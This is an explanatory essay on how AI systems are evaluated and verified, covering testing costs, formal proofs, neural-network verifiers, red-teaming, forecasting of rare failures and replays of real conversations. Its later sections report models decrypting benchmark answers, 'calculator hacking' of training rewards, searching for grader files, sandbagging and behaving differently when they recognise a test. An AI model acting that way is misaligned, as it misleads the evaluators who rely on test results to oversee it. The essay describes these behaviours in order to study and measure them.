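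Software can also reduce the number of runs. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that stops testing where the estimates are already precise or stable enough and continues where they are not. METR's data suggest that this could avoid many runs. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so testers learned mostly about the remaining third by repeating runs. But testers who use early results to decide when to stop have to allow for this in their confidence figures.

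AI has helped least with designing the tests. METR asked models to propose new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the proposals useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which suggests they are less reliable graders where no automatic check exists. They could still do much of the programming for a test designed by a person.

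One AI company suggested that EquiStamp let the company's model find unpublished flaws on the internet instead of buying them. This would be far cheaper, but a benchmark made only of those flaws would omit any the model could not find, and testers need some of these to see where its ability ends.

### Whether cost grows with capability itself

No published data show that the cost of testing grows exponentially with capability. To find out whether it does, someone would have to test models of differing capability for the same claim, at the same level of confidence, and record the full cost each time. Zero Energy reports the nearest comparison, in which cost fell instead of rising. A median run cost 61% less with GPT-6.2 Astra than with GPT-6 Astra and took about a third of the time. However, this comparison covers only the cost of computation for two models on one task.

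The best evidence for the premise is that more capable models can make use of larger token budgets. AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its smaller hacking tests but allowed up to 100 million on its cyber ranges, 40 times as many. It expected performance to keep improving beyond that, especially for recent models. An evaluator trying to find the limits of what models can do may therefore have to use a larger budget for each new model. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* reports AISI's advice to interpret any estimate of a model's hacking risk in light of the computing budget behind it. This evidence shows that low-budget tests can understate what capable models can do, but not how fast the necessary budget grows.

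How fast testing costs grow also depends on how capability is measured. Suppose the cost of a baseline is proportional to the time horizon. Cost then rises linearly if capability is measured in hours, but exponentially if each doubling of the horizon counts as one more point of capability. Neither unit is obviously right. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

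If the cost of a baseline is proportional to the horizon, moving from 27 hours to 37 makes it 37% more expensive. If each extra hour doubled the cost, the same step would make it 1,024 times as expensive, and nothing that METR, AISI or the testers who spoke to Axios have described resembles such an increase. A defender of the premise could still call the cost exponential by measuring progress in doublings of the horizon, but that growth is far milder than the word suggests.

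## Proof as a replacement for exhaustive testing

A proof can cover more inputs than anyone could test, because it relies on how a system works, as Dijkstra advised for the multiplier. A circuit that adds binary numbers is a simple example. It consists of a row of one-bit adders. Each adder takes one digit from each number, a and b, and a carry, c, from its neighbour. It produces one digit of the answer, s, and a new carry, c′. The adder is correct if:

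2c′ + s = a + b + c

An engineer can check a one-bit adder on all eight possible inputs. Now suppose that a row of k adders always gives the right answer. If the engineer attaches one more, it receives the correct carry and adds its own digits correctly, so the longer row is right too. Since a row of one adder is right, rows of every length are right.

A 64-bit adder has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, and eight checks plus this argument cover all of them. The proof covers only the design, so the manufacturer still has to test each chip for defects.

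### Chip verification after the Pentium bug

Intel's Pentium processor divided numbers using a table built into the chip. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) traces the chip's division bug to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition that left out 16 entries. Five of the missing entries caused wrong answers, and the other 11 had no effect. Intel's testers noticed in May 1994 that division was very occasionally inaccurate, before Professor Thomas Nicely drew public attention to it.

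Only about one in nine billion values triggered the bug. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 27 billion random divisions to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A simulation of the design that performed 1,000 divisions a second would take about ten months to run that many.

Engineers could have exposed the bug by trying to prove that the chip divides correctly. Proving that the chip contained exactly the table its designers had defined would not have been enough, because the division would still have been wrong.

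Intel had funded academic research on such proofs since 1990, and it formed its own research group in early 1995, according to *Chips with Confidence*. The group soon applied its methods to parts of the next processor, the Pentium Pro. Intel relied on proof much more heavily by the time the Core i7 went on sale in 2008. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues describe in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* how they made proof the main check on the part of the chip that carries out its basic operations, and dropped coverage-driven testing of that part entirely.

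Engineers used symbolic simulation, which runs a circuit design on letters instead of zeros and ones. Feeding a and b into an "and" gate produces the formula "a and b", which covers all four combinations of input values at once. An engineer then compares the circuit's output formulas with the ones the specification requires.

Proof did not replace the rest of Intel's testing. MacRumors' *Intel Not Taking Any Chances with Core i7* (2008), citing the New York Times, reports that the company was spending more than $500 million a year on testing these chips.

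### Bounding a neural network's outputs

A neural-network verifier tries to prove that a network behaves acceptably for every input in a region, such as every picture that differs only slightly from a given one. It computes a range that is certain to contain all the outputs for that region. If the whole range is acceptable, so is every output.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, can each be anything from −1 to 1. One layer of the network computes their sum and their difference, and the next layer adds those two results:

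(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁

The simplest method tracks only the range of each number. The sum and the difference each lie between −2 and 2, so this method puts the final output between −4 and 4. The true range is −2 to 2, because x₂ cancels out. If the output must stay below 3, the simple method cannot show whether the network meets that requirement. A better method, called CROWN, tracks how each number depends on the original inputs and gives the exact range here.

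Most networks also contain units called ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1. Each unit can output as much as 1, so the simple method gives an upper bound of 2. But the two outputs are never positive at the same time, so the real maximum is 1. A verifier can find this maximum by bounding the sum separately for positive and negative x.

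A verifier that keeps splitting cases will eventually either prove the property or find an input that violates it. With 300 ReLUs there could be 2^300 cases, which is why the problem is hard in the worst case. In practice, many units never change state within the region, so the verifier doesn't have to split on them.

In 2017, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues) made proof practical for a real application. Earlier specialised tools could handle only very small networks, for example with 10 to 20 units in a single hidden layer. Katz and colleagues verified properties of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. They proved, for instance, that the networks would never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was close enough and on a collision course. Some of the checks took days, and a few never finished.

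*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition that now includes those networks as a standard problem, with a limit of about two minutes per check. The table shows some of the other problems.

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers for simple machines | 1,000 to 4,000 | From any safe state, the machine stays safe |
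| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice is acceptable over whole ranges of speed and position |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the same label |
| Image classifier | 3.6 million | Small changes to a given picture do not change its label |

The best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a violation in the other 1,182. The largest network, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters.

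The property in the first row covers every state of the machine within set limits, and the collision-avoidance properties cover part of the range of situations an aircraft could meet. For images, the proofs cover only slightly altered versions of particular pictures, because nobody can write down a formula for "all pictures of a cat". A proof about one picture of a cat does not cover a picture of the same cat from another angle. Ladner and colleagues include one classifier that labels 83.5% of its test pictures correctly. For 66% of the pictures, a verifier could prove that the label would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to two steps on a 255-step scale. For nearly 7%, it did not finish within the limit of 1,000 seconds per picture.

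The sentence classifier has a similar limitation. The verifier checks a box of vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent sentences. Many vectors in the box don't correspond to any sentence, and the vector for a new paraphrase may fall outside it.

Language models are far too large for these tools. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, is almost 5,000 times the size of the largest network in the competition. There are also too many possible texts to check one by one, so, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out, a verifier needs a set of inputs with a compact description, such as all texts that follow a certain grammar. Even an infinitely fast verifier would need a formula for the property, which is easy to write for "the output stays below 3" and very hard to write for "the advice is not harmful".

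### Shorter proofs from understanding the mechanism

Running a model on every possible input proves how accurate it is, but the proof is very long. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to find shorter proofs by first working out how a model does its job. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to test them all. The 151 models they trained had an average accuracy of 99.92%.

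A transformer assigns an amount of attention to each item in its input. These models gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copied the number that received the most. If a list contained 40 and 30, the model gave 40 about 230,000 times as much attention as 30, so it output 40.

The first shortcut uses the model's structure to avoid checking most lists. For example, the researchers proved that the model must get the list 12, 7, 40, 25 right if it gets certain simpler lists right. Each simpler list has 40 as its largest number and 25 as its last, and fills the other places with 40, 25 and at most one of 12 and 7. There are far fewer of these lists, and checking each one helps to verify many others.

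Even shorter proofs consider parts of the model separately. Suppose one part contributes at least 1 point to the right answer, with the minimum occurring when the last number is 5, and another contributes at least 2 points, with the minimum occurring when the last number is 60. Adding these minimums gives a lower bound of only 3 points, although no list can end in both 5 and 60. This method takes less computation, but the proof can't rule out failure on some lists that the model gets right.

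| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 2^47 (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also bound parts separately, with careful estimates | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates | 2^21 (2 million) | 34.9% |
| The crudest approximation of one part | 2^21 (2 million) | 0.0003% |

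Trying every list takes about four million times as much computation as the second proof, which guarantees an accuracy less than five percentage points lower. The saving would be greater for longer lists. According to Gross and colleagues' formulas, lengthening the list from four numbers to ten would multiply the computation by about 170 billion for the exhaustive check but only by about six for the second proof.

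The proofs in the third and fourth rows take about the same amount of computation, but the third guarantees twice the accuracy because the researchers built it using what they knew about which parts of the model vary with which numbers. This is the best evidence in the paper that understanding a mechanism can substitute for computation.

Ordinary testing can nearly match the 95.3% guarantee with 64 runs of the model. A tester who drew 64 lists at random and saw no failures could claim, with 95% confidence, that the model fails on less than 4.7% of lists. The proof removes the remaining doubt. But proofs would be most useful for failure rates too low to test, such as 10^-9, and the short proofs here come nowhere near guaranteeing a rate that low.

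Larger models make the problem worse because small uncertainties compound. Suppose the researchers cannot explain a tiny error in the first layer, and each later layer could at worst double it. After 20 such layers, the proof has to allow for an error about a million times larger, even if the errors mostly cancel in reality. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel.

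People also had to devise these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) instead proposes a general recipe for deriving a proof from a crosscoder, a second network that re-describes a model's internal signals as a list of simpler features. The paper tests the recipe on a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The recipe gave meaningful bounds for single layers of one type, but its bound for the whole model was too loose to guarantee anything.

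A proof of this kind also needs an accurate description of the model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used neural-network verifiers to check the simplified networks that researchers use to interpret language models. They took a sentence, allowed for synonyms of its words, and bounded how far the simplified network could differ from the layer it imitates. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the gap grew in the later layers until the interpretation was arguably meaningless. Training the simplified network with verification in mind cut the proven gap at one layer by about 90%. But the verifiers could handle only one layer at a time, so nobody has yet proved that such a description is accurate for a whole language model.

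### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious plan for using proof is Guaranteed Safe AI, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

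Suppose an AI decides when to charge a large battery that must never get hotter than 60°C. The world model might include the rule that charging heats the battery by at most 2 degrees a minute. The AI proposes to charge it for ten minutes, starting at 30°C. The verifier calculates a maximum of 50°C and approves the plan. This calculation covers every heating rate up to 2 degrees a minute without any physical tests.

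Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in powerful AI. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% a decade.

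The comparison with bridge engineering partly supports proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI, since engineers did come to rely on calculation. But bridge engineers know what a bridge has to do and which forces act on it, and critics doubt that anyone can specify the equivalent for a general-purpose AI.

A temperature limit of 60°C can be specified with one number, but a rule that an AI must never cause harm to a person requires formal definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that neither is easy to formalise. They suggest defining harm separately for each setting, or using several specifications at once so that a mistake in one matters less.

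The world model may also be wrong. If dust blocks the battery's fan and charging heats it by 4 degrees a minute, the approved plan takes it to 70°C. The proof is still valid, but only for a battery with a working fan. Dalrymple and colleagues propose making the model deliberately pessimistic and including uncertainty about the model itself. This works for a battery, where an engineer can allow for a blocked fan. It is much harder for a chatbot, whose effects depend on what millions of people do with its answers. If the model were pessimistic enough to cover everything they might do, the verifier would reject nearly every answer.

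Bloomfield and Rushby call these proposals speculative. That is fair for general-purpose AI, but less so for narrow systems like the battery controller, where engineers already have good models and clear limits.

The strongest reply is to verify only what the AI produces. In the battery example, the verifier checked one plan without examining the AI, and it would have rejected a dangerous plan from any source. The same approach works for a computer program, a chip design or a timetable, as long as someone can state what makes it acceptable. This doesn't prove anything about the AI in general, but it avoids having to verify hundreds of billions of weights.

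Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began Safeguarded AI, the main public programme in this area, in 2024. Its original aims were to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's director, Nora Ammann, says that by May 2026 timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

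ARIA has also cancelled the part of the programme that was to train specialised AI models and moved its £18 million to software tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes this to rapid progress in general AI models, which could use the tools without special training. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. The theory and tools were fully funded by May 2026, but some of the money for applications was still unallocated.

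### When AI writes the proofs

Checking a proof is routine, even when finding it took enormous effort. It is hard to see at a glance which two numbers multiply to make 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 does, whether or not the person who suggested those numbers is honest. An AI can likewise make any number of mistakes while searching for a proof, and a small, well-tested checking program will reject every invalid proof.

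The labour of writing proofs has long limited verification to small, critical programs such as seL4, the core of an operating system. Ammann notes that verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter, but that the work of proof has scaled poorly to larger systems.

AI has already reduced the work needed to build verification tools. A small team at Stony Brook University had Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition for neural-network verifiers. It settled 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it.

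The effect on the cost of verified software is less clear. Ammann cites a case where Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line scientific toolkit by itself, a job estimated to take a human engineer between two and 17 weeks. But she also writes that verification has not kept pace with AI's ability to produce software, and she treats much cheaper verification as a goal the programme has yet to reach.

Speeding up proofs also doesn't shorten the other work. Suppose a team needs ten days to specify what a program should do and 190 days to prove that the program meets the specification. If AI makes the proof ten times faster, the total falls from 200 days to 29, but the specification still takes ten of them, about a third. Ammann expects people's attention to shift to the specifications and assumptions, because the proof checker won't catch errors in them.

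A program written to sort a list can meet its specification and still do something its developers don't want. If the specification says only that the output must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The developers can fix this by also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, but the program could still send a copy of the list to a stranger unless the specification forbids that too.

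A correct proof gives good reason to trust a program, within the limits of its specification, whoever wrote it, but very little reason to trust the AI that produced it. A model that writes a perfect sorting program may still give dangerous medical advice, because the proof doesn't cover medicine. A long record of correct proofs also doesn't show that the model is honest, because the checker would have rejected any incorrect ones.

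The distinction matters most when the AI does more than produce something to check. An agent that writes a verified program may also have access to the company's email and servers while it works, and the proof doesn't cover what it does there. The AI may also help write the specification. Verification tools can make mistakes too, as the competition for neural-network verifiers shows. The organisers can check a reported violation by running the network on the input the tool supplies, but they usually have no proof to check when a tool reports that a property holds. Several tools made mistakes, including one with 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers' long-term goal is to require a proof with each report that a property holds, so that nobody has to trust the tool or the AI that wrote it.

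## How evaluators draw conclusions from incomplete tests

Most claims about language models are still based on tests, because nobody can define a property like "gives harmless advice" precisely enough to prove that a model has it. Evaluators can't run every test, so they narrow the claim until a feasible number of tests can support it, and they choose tests that reveal as much as possible about the cases they leave out.

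### Watching for named dangers

At the 2025 panel recorded by Digital Watch, Chris Painter, METR's director of policy, described how many AI companies narrow their claims by publishing frontier safety policies, which set capability thresholds for specific dangers. For example, if tests showed that a model could help biology undergraduates make a weapon they could not have made without it, the company would need tighter security and a reliable way to deny users that help. Painter argued that these policies replace an abstract dispute about the pace of AI with a testable question. He acknowledged that they are voluntary and differ between companies.

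Much of this testing is meant to detect when a dangerous capability appears, and some of it cannot measure reliability at all. Painter warned the audience not to take it as a sign that developers know how to build a safe AI and are checking each model against that design. A model that passes is too weak to do a particular kind of harm, as far as the testers can tell. That is useful to know, but a weak model can still be unreliable.

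Roman Yampolskiy objected that such tests work only if testers can list every danger. He said a system smarter than its testers could do something they never anticipated, and "we don't know how to test for bugs we haven't seen before". He added that fully testing a finished model takes six months to a year, and that people keep discovering new capabilities after release.

Tests built from a list of dangers can miss dangers nobody listed, but random samples of real use don't need a list. If testers read 3,000 random conversations and find nothing harmful, the 3/n bound gives 95% confidence that each kind of harm they would have recognised occurs in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 conversations, including kinds nobody had thought of. The testers can still miss harms that are too rare to turn up in the sample or too subtle for them to notice.

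### Error bars for related questions

A test score is an estimate from a sample, so it needs a margin of error. If a model answers a share p of n unrelated questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% margin is about twice that.

Benchmark questions are often related, however. Several may concern the same passage or be variants of one puzzle, and a model that gets one right will probably get the others right too. Suppose the questions come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If ρ is 0, the questions are effectively unrelated, and if it is 1, every question in a group has the same result. The standard error becomes:

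√(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

*Humanity's First Exam*, for example, has 544 questions in families of four. A model that scores 97% has a margin of about 1.4 percentage points if the questions are unrelated. If the correlation within families (ρ) is 0.5, the margin is about 2.3 points, and the exam is only as informative as 218 unrelated questions. The five best models scored between 96% and 98%, so their separate scores are weak evidence for a ranking. Comparing the models question by question would be more precise, because they all took the same exam.

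The margin of error applies to other questions written and selected in the same way, but it doesn't account for differences between an exam and real use.

### Choosing the next question

A tester learns little by asking a strong model easy questions, since it will get nearly all of them right. Adaptive tests choose each question in the light of the answers so far. They rely on item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests. In its simplest version, each model has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty b, measured on the same scale:

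chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right.

Suppose a new model correctly answers a question of difficulty 0 and one of difficulty 1, then fails one of difficulty 2. The ability that best fits these results is about 1.8. From that estimate, the formula gives the model an 86% chance of correctly answering an unseen question of difficulty 0 and a 10% chance for one of difficulty 4. With only three answers, the estimate is very rough, with a margin of about 2.6 either way. The next question should have a difficulty close to 1.8, where the result is hardest to predict and therefore most informative.

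The information in one answer is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer. For a model with an ability of 2, a question of difficulty 2 gives 0.25 units of information, and one of difficulty −2 gives about 0.018. A tester needs 45 of the harder questions or about 630 of the easier ones to reduce the standard error to 0.3. METR's time horizon is based on a similar idea, but it uses the time a task takes a person instead of the task's difficulty.

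An adaptive test can skip questions only by assuming that one difficulty scale fits them all. Leading models that excel at mathematics have failed to count coffee mugs, and a test that put both skills on one scale would skip the counting question for these models. The difficulty ratings also come from earlier models' results, so they may be wrong for a new model with different strengths. Adaptive tests hardly help with rare failures either. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million uses, apparently at random, choosing questions by difficulty won't make that failure likely to show up.

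### Whether a test measures what it claims to

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's guidance on tests by outside evaluators sorts most claims into three types: that a model can plausibly do something, that a safeguard withstands an attack, and that one model outperforms another under equivalent conditions. The same behaviour can distort these claims in different ways. If a model refuses to write an exploit, a capability test may record that it doesn't know how. If the model finds a way to pass the scoring program without doing the task, its score may indicate a skill it hasn't shown.

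BrowseComp, a benchmark of how well models can find obscure facts on the web, provides an example of the second problem. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. This is arguably harder than the original task, but a correct answer obtained this way is not evidence that the model is good at searching.

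At the 2025 panel, Anja Kaspersen of the engineering organisation IEEE argued for breaking broad concepts like "trust" into narrow properties that people can check separately. For instance, a system that withstands stress may still be unfair, and testing for each property requires different methods. Boulbaba Ben Amor, of the Abu Dhabi company Inception, wanted more tests of finished products, because people use a model together with the safety filters and other software around it. Rachel Adams pointed out that the people who build models often also write the benchmarks, even though the same technology can fail differently in different parts of the world. A medical chatbot might pass every test in English but misread a common way of describing pain in Zulu.

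Testers can check a test by running it on a model with a known fault. GPT-4o gave hostile answers to unrelated questions after researchers fine-tuned it on insecure code. If that version scored as well as the original on a test for harmful tendencies, the test would have missed the fault. This check works only for faults that researchers know how to create, and a deliberately created fault may be easier to detect than one that arises in ordinary training.

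### Red teams and auditing agents

A red team is a group of people who try to make a system fail. An auditing agent is an AI model that does similar work automatically. It invents scenarios, talks to the model under test over many turns, and passes the transcripts to a judge, usually another model. Red teams and auditing agents focus on situations where problems seem likely, so they find failures that thousands of ordinary requests might not expose.

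Results from auditing agents don't show how often a model will fail in ordinary use. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 scenarios and the model misbehaves in 40. That 4% rate applies only to the agent's scenarios. A more skilful agent might get 20% from the same model, while ordinary users might see one failure in a million uses. If the agent finds no misbehaviour, the result is also hard to interpret, because the model may be safe or the search may have been poor.

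Comparing two independent searches can suggest how many flaws both missed. Suppose one red team finds 30 flaws, another finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all flaws, there are 20 / 0.4 = 50 in total. The teams have found 38 different ones, so about 12 remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. For software, the estimate is usually too low because both teams tend to find the same easy flaws. It also doesn't measure how often the remaining flaws will cause problems or how serious those problems will be.

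Developers can also turn known failures into tests. OpenAI built adversarial evaluations from incidents involving a model designed to work for long periods. It found that improving the model's results on these evaluations also led to safer behaviour in production. This is evidence that the tests reflected the model's behaviour in actual use, though only for the kinds of failure that had already happened.

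### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A developer may test a model on 1,000 requests and then release it to users who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate what will happen at the larger scale, even if no failure appears in the test.

The method relies on the fact that a model's response to the same query can vary. A model that refuses a request for a dangerous recipe may still give the recipe once in 3,000 tries. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability, p. Recording one response per query gives little information about p, because queries with probabilities of one in 3,000 and one in nine million will both almost certainly produce a refusal.

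The forecast has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries from the same distribution as those the model will meet in use.
2. Estimate p for each query.
3. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of how rare such a score is.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

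The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution takes one of three forms. In one of these, the score of the riskiest of n queries rises in proportion to ln n. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect that form here, but it remains an assumption. If it holds, −ln p for the riskiest query falls by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The table shows an invented case in which that factor is two.

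| Queries | −ln p for the riskiest query | Chance that it elicits the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 |

A tester with 1,000 queries can measure the first two rows and forecast the others. If the tester collected only one response to each query, they would almost certainly see no failures, and the 3/n bound would limit the failure probability to 0.3%. That bound is correct but too loose to show whether 100,000 queries will produce a failure. The forecast can show this because it uses the shape of the tail.

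The riskiest query is only part of the danger. If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

In the hypothetical example, the riskiest of 100,000 queries has about a 14% chance of producing the behaviour, but the chance that at least one query produces it is slightly over 50%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

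Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make ten chemical and nine biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from small samples, and compared the forecasts with results from much larger samples. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because they could calculate it from the model's scores for each word without generating thousands of responses.

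When researchers used the method on 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores. The next table compares its typical errors with those of a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

| Forecast | Typical error, tail method | Typical error, bell curve |
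|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest query | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a chosen risk level | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 queries | 20-fold | 320-fold |

A forecast that is off by a factor of 50 can still be useful here because most of these probabilities were tiny. The average error for the riskiest query was under two percentage points. The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low makes the system seem safer than it is. The tail method was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

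A smaller experiment came closer to testing the real question, whether the model gives useful instructions in any wording. The team used Claude 3.5 Haiku to generate at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries. Forecasts for the riskiest query were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether that query would elicit the behaviour more than half the time.

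Jones and colleagues also studied ordinary users. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions on topics such as whether to avoid being shut down. The method's forecast for the worst system prompt was off by five percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. Its advantage was much smaller in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the sample had yet made the model prefer the bad option. There the method was off by 14 points and the bell curve by 18. A model's choice on a written question may also differ from what it would do with real tools.

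### Where the extrapolation breaks

Evaluators who use this method assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. This assumption fails when attackers study each refusal and adjust their next request, or when ordinary users find new uses for a better model.

The sample must also reach far enough into the tail to show its shape. For example, the model that researchers trained to write insecure code does so only when a certain phrase appears. If one real query in a million contains that phrase, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none. The ten highest scores will then come from ordinary queries, and the line through them won't reflect the separate group for which the probability of insecure code is close to 1. Even without such a group, a line through ten points can shift considerably from one sample to the next.

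Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would require running that many. They expect the trend to continue, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending it by a factor of a million. Forecasters also need a way to recognise the behaviour automatically, so the method is an answer to Yampolskiy's objection only for dangers that someone has already described.

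### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI on two of these problems. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, deleted the old model's last response, and had the new model write a replacement. A grading model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad responses served as the forecast for deployment. They studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. With this method, evaluators don't have to invent queries, and they don't need to extrapolate for failures common enough to appear in such a sample.

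Across three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven of 13 for tests built from prompts that had previously caused trouble.

Overall, the replays did not predict GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Before checking the results, Williams and colleagues had predicted that they would. Many rates had barely changed, so the simple assumption was hard to beat. The replays did better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate had changed substantially, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

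The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", which first appeared in GPT-5.1 as a way of gaming the training reward. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most large errors arose because the replay differed from the real service, for instance in how tools behaved. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so better engineering could remove much of the error.

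Williams and colleagues also searched the replayed conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, and found that this search would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. This partly answers Yampolskiy, since nobody had to list the problem in advance. But they expected to detect new behaviours only if they occurred in about three or more of every 100,000 responses, so they would miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. The main study also excluded business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files, where a failure might do more damage than in an ordinary chat.

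Outside researchers usually cannot see a company's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, by OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll (2026), uses public chat data instead. The replay study found that one such collection, WildChat, gave weaker but still informative forecasts.

### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model responds to a request in a test as it would in real use. A similar assumption failed for Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced pollution. Regulators could have repeated the tests for years without learning what the cars emitted on the road.

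Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes two ways a model might exploit this ability. It might deliberately do badly to hide a dangerous capability, which researchers call sandbagging, or it might behave better than it would in real use.

Suppose a model does something forbidden in 1% of the uses it believes are real and never when it believes it is being tested. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 0.1%. If it recognises all of them, three million tests without a failure will support an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate, while the true rate in use is 10,000 times higher. Running more of the same tests would shrink the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

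An exhaustive test would include every input the model could receive in deployment, and a model cannot distinguish a real request from an exact copy. A sample of artificial tests leaves out many of those inputs, and the tests often have features that real requests lack, such as a suspiciously convenient chance to cheat. This gap is more dangerous than an ordinary gap in coverage because the model's behaviour may depend on those features.

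Models now commonly recognise that they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported evaluation awareness rates of 1% to 2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. Some models reasoned about what the grader wanted and searched for files with names like "grader.py". OpenAI also found, in research published in March 2026, that models came to reason more about their own situation during reinforcement learning. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes work by the Singapore laboratory Neo Research in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on a measure of evaluation awareness. These percentages come from different tests and definitions, so they don't form a single trend.

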